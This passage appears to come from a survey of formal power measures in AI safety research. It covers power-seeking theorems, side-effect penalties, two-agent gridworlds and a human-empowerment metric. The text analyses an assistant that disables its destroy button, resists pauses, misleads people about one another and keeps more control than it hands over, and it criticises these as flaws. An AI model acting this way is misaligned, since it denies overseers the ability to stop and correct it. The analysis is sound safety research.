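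The definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. The northern state gives access to every outcome available from the other state, plus one more. But going north is a detour for an agent that does not want the extra outcome, and going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3.

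Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems all involve a single agent.

### Penalties for changing what an agent can attain

Before the theorems, researchers used attainable reward to discourage side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for moving a box may forget to mention the vase in its way. Listing everything the robot should leave alone is impractical, so the designer can penalise large changes in what the robot could do afterwards.

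Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed such a penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could expect under that function after taking action a in state s. The agent's new reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait)

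The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the robot could get 8 on one and 6 on the other if it waited. If pushing a box into a corner changes these to 3 and 7, the penalty is (5 + 1) / 14, or 0.43 when λ is 1. Gains count as well as losses, so the method also discourages the agent from gaining abilities that its task does not require.

Victoria Krakovna and co-authors had developed a related penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It compares the agent's present state s with a baseline state b, where the agent would be if it had done nothing:

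penalty = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(0, reach(b, x) − reach(s, x)), summed over all states x

The reachability of state x falls as the number of steps the agent needs to reach it grows, and is zero if the agent can never reach it. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states. It resembles attainable utility preservation with an auxiliary goal of reaching x for each state x, except that it ignores gains in reachability.

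Both penalties were early attempts, tested on small grids. One test came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple environments for studying unsafe behaviour. The agent has to get past a box that it can push but not pull. If it takes the quickest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box stays forever. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The agent's reward does not depend on where the box ends up, but a hidden score deducts 10 points for leaving it in a corner and 5 for leaving it against a wall.

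A simple penalty for making the starting position unreachable does not help, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box by either route. Relative reachability distinguishes the two routes because pushing the box into a corner rules out many more arrangements than the other route does.

Krakovna and co-authors tested both penalties with several baselines and found that the choice of baseline mattered. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would change the world. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The "stepwise" baseline, which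 is what would follow if the agent waited now, avoids both problems.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With only one random auxiliary reward, the agent could complete its task while avoiding many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the same penalty.

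The penalty protects other people only indirectly, because it measures what the agent could attain. If breaking a vase doesn't affect any of a robot's auxiliary rewards, the robot receives no penalty for breaking it. The 2020 result suggests that random rewards often overlap enough with what people care about, but this may not hold outside the worlds tested.

### Two agents on a grid

On simple maps, POWER for a single agent behaves much like centrality. In *Instrumental convergence*, a series of experiments at the company Gladstone AI, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) calculated it for an agent in a maze. An agent that cared almost entirely about the next step had the most POWER at junctions, wherever they were. When the agent planned further ahead, its POWER was concentrated near the centre of the maze.

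They then added a second agent. One agent, H, stood for a human and the other, A, for a much faster-learning AI. The calculation had three steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, and find H's optimal policy while A moves at random.
2. Freeze H's policy, and find A's optimal policy against it.
3. Let both agents follow these policies, and average their future rewards over many pairs, as in the formula for POWER.

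H's POWER therefore measures how well a human would do by following old habits in a world that the AI has learned to exploit.

On a three-by-three grid, the two agents could occupy the same cell, so there were 81 combinations of positions. When the agents always had the same reward function, their POWER was identical in every combination. H's POWER was highest when both were in the centre. It was 0.914 with H in the centre and A in a corner, and 0.921 with the positions reversed. H benefited more from A's freedom of movement than from its own, because A was better at pursuing their shared goal.

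When the reward functions were independent, H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner, and it lost POWER as A gained options. A's POWER hardly depended on where H was. The correlation between their POWER scores across all positions was about −0.5. Raising it to zero required a correlation of about 0.2 between the rewards, which the researchers produced by giving the agents identical goals in a fifth of the draws.

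They repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells, and also tried forbidding the agents from occupying the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they were next to each other, but it increased conflict between far-sighted agents. A had the most POWER when it was two steps from trapping H in a dead end. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

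Harris calls the general pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that agents with unrelated goals tend to value opposite positions. The grid results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the researchers drew a separate reward for every combination of positions. Each time A moved, H faced a completely different set of rewards. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, and they could share cells, neither would have affected the other and the correlation would have been zero. The dead end is better evidence because A can physically restrict H's movements there.

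The conflict also depends on H being unable to adapt to A. Harris calls the evidence anecdotal and notes that the results change with the behaviour H expects from A during its own training.

In other settings, one actor's power need not reduce another's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with any topping someone else suggested. Each person can then bring about any outcome, so they all have complete power over the order. They can't all have it once they want different things and stop giving way.

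### The choice of goals and outcomes

POWER depends on which goals the analyst includes and how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. Their theorems avoid this problem by covering most rearrangements of any distribution over goals, but calculating a particular actor's POWER still requires choosing one distribution.

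The choice of reward distribution affects how much more power one person has than another, as well as the scale. Suppose Ana can bring about 50 of 100 possible outcomes and Ben can bring about 10. With independent uniform rewards, their POWER is almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.91. If each goal instead rewards exactly one of the 100 outcomes, chosen at random, their POWER is 0.5 and 0.1. The diminishing returns in the k / (k + 1) formula come from assuming that people find many outcomes nearly as good as their favourite.

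Changing the distribution can also reverse a ranking. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict agents' choices when we know almost nothing about their goals. His proof compares two kinds of control. To illustrate them, suppose Ana has four possible job postings. Under plan X, she rules out one posting and gets one of the other three at random. Under plan Y, she chooses one posting to receive with probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6.

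| Ana's preferences | Expected value of plan X | Expected value of plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| One posting is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One posting is worth 1 and the others 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Each posting has an independent uniform value | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Someone who is easy to please mainly needs to avoid the worst outcome, while someone who is hard to please needs a good chance of the best one. POWER with uniform rewards gives the plans equal scores, so it does not capture this difference.

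Positions can still be partially ranked. Tarsney shows that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything the alternative does and more. If the position expands the possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, almost every such agent will choose it. Both conditions are uncommon because real choices usually involve giving something up. But near-absolute power comes close to meeting them, since an actor that can bring about almost anything can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more predictive for an AI system with a good chance of dominating the world than for one that has to live among many rivals.

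The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it helps one pursue them by definition. Tarsney replies that the results also show when an agent would give something up or take a risk to gain power, which is not trivial. Turner and colleagues' detour example supports this reply, because in it the position with more POWER is usually the wrong choice.

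How the analyst divides up outcomes matters as much as the goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad concludes that either we can make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case we also learn little about shutdown by counting states.

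This is a serious objection to POWER as a measure, whatever it means for AI risk. If an analyst describes one final state as nine states that the agent can choose between, the agent's POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.9 although nothing in the world has changed. Using a list of goals that people might actually have would reduce the problem, since few people would care which of the nine states they reached.

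A commenter on Harris's experiments raised the related doubt that a machine designed only to make paperclips might be useless for every other goal, and so have low POWER, yet be powerful in the ordinary sense. Harris replied that such a machine would probably first gather resources useful for many goals, then lose POWER as it turned them into paperclips. But if so, its POWER could be falling just as its effect on the world was greatest.

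### Optimal policies and trained systems

Like many measures, POWER assumes that the agent always finds the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows.

Correcting POWER for what an agent knows can reverse a ranking. In one example, going left gives an agent a choice of two final states, and going right gives a choice of three. But two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knew everything would have a POWER of 0.67 on the left and 0.75 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can reliably reach only one state on the right, so its POWER there is 0.5, less than the 0.67 on the left. The corrected version is more realistic, but it requires a model of what the agent knows.

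The theorems are also limited by their assumption that the policy is optimal, which is rarely true of a trained AI system. Turner and Tadepalli addressed this in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (2022), and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter on learned policies. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to a small set of outcomes corresponds to several that lead to a larger set, most settings lead to the larger set.

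The result also covers many agents that do not always find the best outcome. In the example with shutdown and two rooms, suppose the robot picks at random between the outcomes worth at least 2. Averaged over the six assignments of rewards, it shuts down a third of the time, just as an optimal robot would. However, the result only counts possible settings, and training does not pick settings at random.

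Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging that person's values would favour a crime, but this does not make a crime likely, because upbringing and moral learning do not assign values at random. Likewise, we can infer little about an AI system from a count of reward functions unless we know how its training selects among them. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards and that some rearrangements are more likely than others.

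In a 2023 paper, Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed the agent was equally likely to learn any of them. This answers part of the objection, but it still assumes equal likelihood. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses these results to argue for human override, treats it as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

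Thorstad also argues that even a proven tendency to seek POWER would not show that AI systems will disempower humanity, since an agent could seek POWER in order to help people or save whales. He cites Gallow's point that removing humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney grants that future systems' values might make them averse to power, or be good enough to make their power harmless, but thinks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be reason enough to worry.

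Both are right about different questions. The theorems give a reason to check for power-seeking and identify environments where it would serve many goals. They don't give the probability that a particular system will seek power, which has to be estimated from evidence about its training and behaviour.

Turner has become more sceptical of applying the theory to real systems. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kind of alignment we want. He later argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, since rewards change a network during training but the network need not adopt reward as its goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says there is no good evidence that future language models would pose an existential risk without anyone directing them towards a large task. His remaining worries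 include people giving AI systems such tasks, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power and wealth in opaque automated systems and their owners.

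## Measuring what people can achieve when an AI system assists them

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure what people could achieve when an AI system assists them, rather than what the system itself could achieve. They published a first version of their metric in 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and a revised one in August 2026, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The metric estimates how many goals each person could achieve given how an AI system behaves, then combines the estimates across people, time and possible futures. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to choose actions that raise the result. Such a system would not have to find out what anyone actually wants, because the metric covers a wide range of goals people might have.

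### From a single goal to individual power

In the formulas, a goal is a set of states, such as all those in which a worker is inside an office. The worker's goal-attainment capability, C, is the discounted probability of reaching one of those states if the worker tried to:

C(s) = 1 if the goal holds in state s

C(s) = 0 if s is a final state and the goal does not hold there

C(s) = γ × the average of C over the possible next states, in all other cases

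The average depends on a model of how the person would pursue the goal, including their mistakes, and on how other people and the AI system would act. Suppose a lock opens on 80 per cent of tries and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A worker who keeps trying the lock has a capability of 0.88 for getting inside, while one who forgets to try it half the time has 0.78. An AI system cannot raise the score by collecting resources for people and never letting them use any, because C counts only goals that they would reach.

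Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms, conditions that they think such a measure should meet. For capability, C, they require that only the probabilities of different courses of events matter, that C is 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that C is 1 exactly when the goal already holds. These axioms and a few more technical ones still allow many formulas. They choose the discounted probability because it is the simplest, and describe this choice as pragmatic.

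A person's individual power, in bits, combines their capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the goals

Four axioms largely determine this form:

- **Independence:** a goal that is equally attainable in two situations should not affect which of them gives more power. This leads to a sum.
- **Reliability:** shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. This requires ζ to be greater than 1.
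- **Delay:** delaying every goal equally should not change the ranking of situations. This leads to a power of C.
- **Additivity:** if a person's life has two unrelated parts, their power should be the sum of their power in each. This leads to the logarithm.

A person who can choose any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The table uses the earlier example of Ana, who requests rooms from an unreliable booking system. It sets ζ to 2, counts only the rooms as goals, and ignores delay.

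| Ana's position | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between 2 rooms with certainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Chooses among 4 rooms, succeeds half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Chooses among 16 rooms, succeeds a quarter of the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Gets one of 4 rooms at random, whatever she does | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Unlike empowerment, individual power ranks the first position highest. Heitzig and Potham favour a ζ of 2 because, as the last row shows, leaving everything to chance then scores as far below zero as complete control scores above it.

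As with POWER, splitting one attainable goal into several variants raises the score. Heitzig and Potham recognise that this could distort the score or allow manipulation. They suggest treating every state of the model as a goal, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides the world.

### Protecting a person's last choice

Helping one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts in which an assistant helped a user with a bystander present. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. A metric that guides an AI system therefore has to cover everyone the system affects.

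Heitzig and Potham combine individual power scores as follows:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

A person with power I adds 2^(−ξI) to a total that measures lack of power. Someone with no choice adds 1, and someone with enormous power adds almost nothing. This form follows mainly from two axioms: adding an all-powerful person should leave P unchanged, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should raise P. The constant ξ sets the strength of this aversion to inequality.

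Suppose Ana and Ben each have one bit, meaning a choice between two goals, and ξ is 1. An AI system could take away Ana's choice to give Ben more.

| Ana's power | Ben's power | Total lack of power | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 |
| 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | −0.32 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | 1 + 0.001 = 1.001 | −0.001 |

No gain for Ben can make up for Ana's loss, because she alone already adds 1 to the total. But this protection is weaker if several people benefit. If Carl also starts with one bit, the total starts at 1.5. Taking Ana's choice away then lowers the total if Ben and Carl each end up with more than two bits, so the AI system would do it.

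Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k others who start with one bit each can outweigh the loss of a person's last bit, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For this guarantee to cover a million beneficiaries, ξ must be about 20. At that level, the people with the least power determine almost the whole score. Giving a quarter of a bit to one person with no choice would then justify reducing a million other people from four options each to two. Heitzig and Potham grant that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. That idea supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone, but it does not obviously support such a large sacrifice for a small gain.

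Trades are easier when people have many options. With ξ at 1, if Ana and Ben each had 20 options, an AI system could take one of Ana's if it gave Ben two more. If Ben had 40, it would have to give him five more.

An AI system following the metric splits a resource evenly if each extra unit adds no more power than the one before, but may split it unevenly if each extra unit adds more. Suppose two people share one unit, and each person's power in bits is the square of the amount they hold. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, and their total lack of power is 1.68. Giving everything to one of them reduces the total to 1.5, so the AI system would do that.

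### Time and uncertainty

The last step combines P over future periods and over the different ways that events could turn out:

L = −log₂ of the average, over possible futures, of (Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ

Here Pₜ is the value of P after t periods, and γ is now the AI system's discount factor. The axioms for this step, such as preferring power sooner to the same power later, allow three forms for each of the two combinations. Heitzig and Potham pick the forms that penalise uncertainty and variation over time, because they want an AI system to reduce both.

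Suppose there is one person, all the constants are 1 and there is no discounting. Two periods with one bit of power each give a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while no power in the first period and two bits in the second give 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is worse. A single period with an even chance of zero or two bits gives an average of 0.625, which is worse than the 0.5 for one bit with certainty. When ρ is 1, an AI system can calculate L one step at a time, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

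The AI system picks each action with a probability that rises with L, so it does not always take the action with the highest score. With the proposed formula and the setting used in an experiment, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely to be chosen. The stated reason for avoiding full maximisation is that the metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice those.

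### Menus, confirmation and commitments

Heitzig and Potham worked out what an assistant following the metric would do in several simple situations. In the first, it decides how many options to offer. Each option achieves a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β measures how carefully the person chooses. Individual power is highest when

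k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β of 3 and ζ of 2, this is 19 options.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. Maximising individual power gives a more sensible limit of 19 options, but that still seems a lot for someone who picks the wrong option almost half the time. The limit depends on ζ as well as on the person, and disappears as ζ approaches 1.

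The assistant also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B but, when asked which, gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.99. The assistant acts only after hearing the same answer k times in a row, and starts again if the answers differ. The person's capability is 0.891 if the assistant acts on the first answer, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks for one. It always obeys eventually, because a person whose orders it never carried out would have no capability.

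The 2025 version predicted two confirmations for the same person. The only difference is that it did not discount the time taken by the final, successful round of questions. The tendency to check seems robust, but the exact number of confirmations is not.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the assistant to make binding commitments about how it will respond to orders. In the example in the 2025 version, the assistant can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the assistant labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a person who never makes mistakes can get either task and has one bit of power. If the assistant plans a response to each button but keeps the plan secret, the person has to guess. The person's capability for each goal is then one half, which gives −1 bit when ζ is 2. If the assistant simply does A without asking, the person has 0 bits.

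In this example, someone who presses the intended button with probability p has a power of log₂(2p²), which is negative if p is below about 0.71. The assistant would then score higher by choosing a task itself. The preference for reliability therefore gives the assistant a reason to take choices away from the people who are worst at making them, unless it can help them choose better.

### Pausing and destroying the assistant

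In another situation, the assistant decides whether to leave on the buttons that pause and destroy it. A working button gives the person another option, but pressing it deprives them of the assistant's help. The assistant usually leaves the pause button on and switches off the destroy button, because only destruction ends its help permanently.

The 2025 version gives figures for a person who can achieve 100 goals with the assistant's help and has a 1 per cent chance of pressing each button per period. The assistant switches off both buttons only if the person could achieve about one goal without it. It never leaves the destroy button on when its help is useful. If the chance of destruction falls to 0.1 per cent, it leaves that button on when the person could achieve at least 92 goals alone.

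The 2026 version states power in bits, but its proof appears to go on treating the numbers as counts of goals. For an assistant that raises a person's power from 90 to 100, it finds that the pause button stays on if the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11. But ten bits means a thousand times as many goals. With ξ and η set to 1, the metric's own formula keeps the pause button on only if

γ × p × (2ᵈ − 1) < 1

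where p is the chance of a pause in each period and d is the number of bits that the person loses during one. For a loss of ten bits, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. For a loss of one bit, there is no limit.

The general conclusion still holds after the correction, but the more people rely on an assistant, the more reason it has to prevent a pause. This is a serious weakness in a safety mechanism, because people would most need to be able to stop a system they depended on heavily. The assistant also judges for itself how much it helps, and could overestimate this.

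### Doubts about the metric as an objective

Heitzig and Potham point out several other effects that people might not want, such as an assistant gaining more power than the person it serves. In one example, the assistant opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control different parts of the world. It keeps most of the switches, because handing them over would delay opening the next box, and gives people only those with labels they can read. The metric does not count the assistant's power, so the growing gap does not lower the score. They say it is debatable whether this matters as long as people's power is also growing. For anyone worried about concentrated power, leaving out the assistant's power is a large omission, particularly if a few people own the assistant.

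An assistant might also mislead people about one another. Suppose two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other with certainty. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Someone who expects the other not to cooperate does better by cooperating. If the assistant makes both wrongly expect the other not to cooperate, both cooperate. With ζ of 2 and ξ of 1, P is then −1.83, compared with −3.32 when they predict each other correctly and only one cooperates. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs of this kind.

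The paper also warns that a system that helps build the world model behind its score, or choose the list of goals, could end up with a "convenient" version in which people seem more powerful than they are. People might also come to depend on the assistant. One suggested remedy is to make the assistant assume that it has a small chance of failing in every period, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. The paper does not study how much power people have over one another's power, and it calls for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

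The experimental evidence so far is limited. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained an assistant on a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. The assistant's only reward was the person's power, with every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without information about the person's actual goal. But all five runs used the same map and a single person, so they did not test the metric's most distinctive part, its rules for combining the power of several people.

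### Goal revelation and a chain of bounds

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the amount of information, in bits, that an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the person has one of N equally likely goals, revelation is at most log₂ N bits. They prove that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

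Empowerment here is their own version, which covers the whole path of states. The floor is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), the uncertainty about an event with probability e. If e is at least (N − 1)/N, which is the error rate of a random guess, the floor is zero.

The proof has four steps:

1. An observer guesses the goal by checking which goal the path satisfied. This requires that no path satisfies two goals. The guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so its error rate is at most e.
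2. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that an observer with error rate e has at most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1) bits of uncertainty left. Subtracting this from the original log₂ N bits gives the floor.
3. The goal affects the path only through the person's actions. The path therefore cannot reveal more about the goal than the amount of information that passes from the actions to the path. People also react to what they see, so this step needs a rule for channels with feedback that James Massey published in 1990.
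4. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could pass to the path. The person's real behaviour is one way of acting, so it cannot pass more.

For example, suppose a person has two possible goals, attains whichever they pursue 90 per cent of the time, and gets the same result when they fail at either. With ζ at 1 and no discounting, individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, and the floor on revelation is 0.53 bits. The result actually reveals 0.9 bits about the goal, because a success identifies the goal and a failure gives no information about it.

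Although the floor has to be below empowerment, individual power can be above it. With ζ at 1, if Ana chooses among 16 rooms and succeeds 25 per cent of the time, she has two bits of individual power but only one bit of empowerment.

### Seven useless switches and a scrambled interface

The chain does not work in reverse. High empowerment guarantees neither revelation nor attainment, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps. An assistant can choose between two interfaces:

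- **The switchboard** has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about, and all four doors stay shut. At each step the person can flip one switch or wait. That makes eight choices per step and 8³ = 512 paths, so empowerment is 9 bits.
- **The working interface** opens the doors but disables the switches. The person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout. That makes 13 paths, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

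| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Working interface | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switchboard, and adding more switches or steps would widen the gap in scores without limit. The switchboard still scores higher if we count only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues originally did, because it can end in 64 patterns (6 bits) and the working interface in only five states (2.32 bits).

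This is a strong objection to using empowerment as a goal for assistants, because real environments contain vast numbers of details that nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of the position of each dust particle in a room. Individual power avoids the problem only if the list of goals leaves such details out. If the list included every pattern of the switches, the switchboard would also have more individual power, again 6 bits against 2.32.

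The second counterexample shows that high revelation does not guarantee attainment. Swapping the outputs of the interface that delivers either of two goals 90 per cent of the time means that a person who asks for tea usually gets coffee, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap still learns as much as before about what the person wanted.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal | Floor |
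|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

The example assumes that the person keeps pressing the same buttons. In practice, most people would soon notice that the outputs were swapped and adapt. The result matters more for decisions that people make only once, or where they can't easily tell what the system did. But it still rules out revelation as an objective, because that objective would reward a system equally for the correct interface and the swapped one.

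### How often the measures agree

The counterexamples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. Observers started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal and were left with 1.83. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from chance in the outcomes, and 0.14 bits arose because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

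The same state scored highest on both empowerment and revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. When two measures disagreed, the best state on one was usually close to the best on the other. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96 per cent of the others on revelation.

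The simulation made agreement more likely, though, because it had no useless switches or swapped outputs. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. In a real environment with far more of both, an analyst could not safely use one of these measures in place of another.

### A floor that comes from interaction logs

Individual power depends on what people would do if they had goals they may not have, which records of their behaviour cannot show directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound under revelation, using two statistics available from logs. This bound also allows one path to satisfy several goals. The first statistic, p, is the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they are pursuing. The second, q, is the share of all possible goals that an average session satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them.

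revelation ≥ p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The table applies this to an invented assistant with 20 possible goals, each equally common.

| Users who attain their goal (p) | Goals satisfied per session | Chance rate (q) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 10% | 1.97 bits |
| 80% | 10 | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 2 | 10% | 0.74 bits |
| 10% | 2 | 10% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 2 | 10% | 0.15 bits |

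The floor is lower when sessions satisfy many goals regardless of what users want, so an assistant gets little credit for success that does not depend on the user. But the floor has a flaw, shown in the last row. It is higher when users never get what they want than when they succeed at the chance rate, because consistent failure also carries information about their goals. Anyone who monitors an assistant should therefore track p and q directly and check that p is well above q.

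Finding out what each user was trying to do is harder. User ratings are a poor substitute for knowing this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against using the floor as a reward in training, because a system would then learn to influence the measurement.

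Logs also cover only the goals people still pursue. Suppose a company's assistant makes refunds impossible to get, and after a few months customers stop asking for them. The success rate p falls at first, then recovers as the failed requests disappear from the records. Individual power would stay lower, because it includes the capability to get a refund whether or not anyone is trying. To detect this loss, an auditor would have to test the assistant on requests users no longer make.

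## The same organisation under different measures

A small committee with an AI system attached shows how much the measures differ. Members A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The AI system, D, has no vote, but at each meeting it must propose one of four motions. If the motion fails, the status quo continues, so there are five possible outcomes. Members see the motion before they vote, and all messages between the four actors pass through C.

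The scores below are for the start of a meeting and assume that everyone except the actor being scored behaves at random, so members toss a coin and D picks any of the four proposals. The last column is for an outsider with no part in the decision.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 50 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf measure | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
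| Betweenness | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| POWER | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.6125 | 0.5 |
| Individual power (bits) | 0.19 | −0.68 | −0.68 | −0.07 | −1.23 |

C comes first on betweenness, D on empowerment, and A on everything else.

### Where the numbers come from

A motion passes if A and at least one other member support it. A is therefore critical unless B and C both vote no, which they do a quarter of the time. B is critical only when A votes yes and C votes no, and C is critical only when A votes yes and B votes no, so B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote.

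D's proposal passes in three of the eight voting patterns. D is in the same position as Ana with her unreliable room bookings, so its empowerment is 3/8 × log₂ 4 = 0.75 bits. If A votes yes, the motion passes three times in four, and if A votes no, it always fails. This channel has a capacity of 0.56 bits. B's support only raises the chance of passing from 1/4 to 1/2, so an observer learns very little about B's vote from the outcome.

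For POWER, each outcome has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in Turner and colleagues' uniform case. A voter with a Banzhaf measure of ψ then has a POWER of 0.5 + ψ/6, because an outsider gets 0.5 and being able to choose between the proposal and the status quo adds 1/6 on average. The two measures therefore rank the voters in the same way. D can put forward its favourite of the four proposals, which is worth 0.8 on average. It gets that proposal 3/8 of the time and the status quo otherwise, so its POWER is 3/8 × 0.8 + 5/8 × 0.5 = 0.6125.

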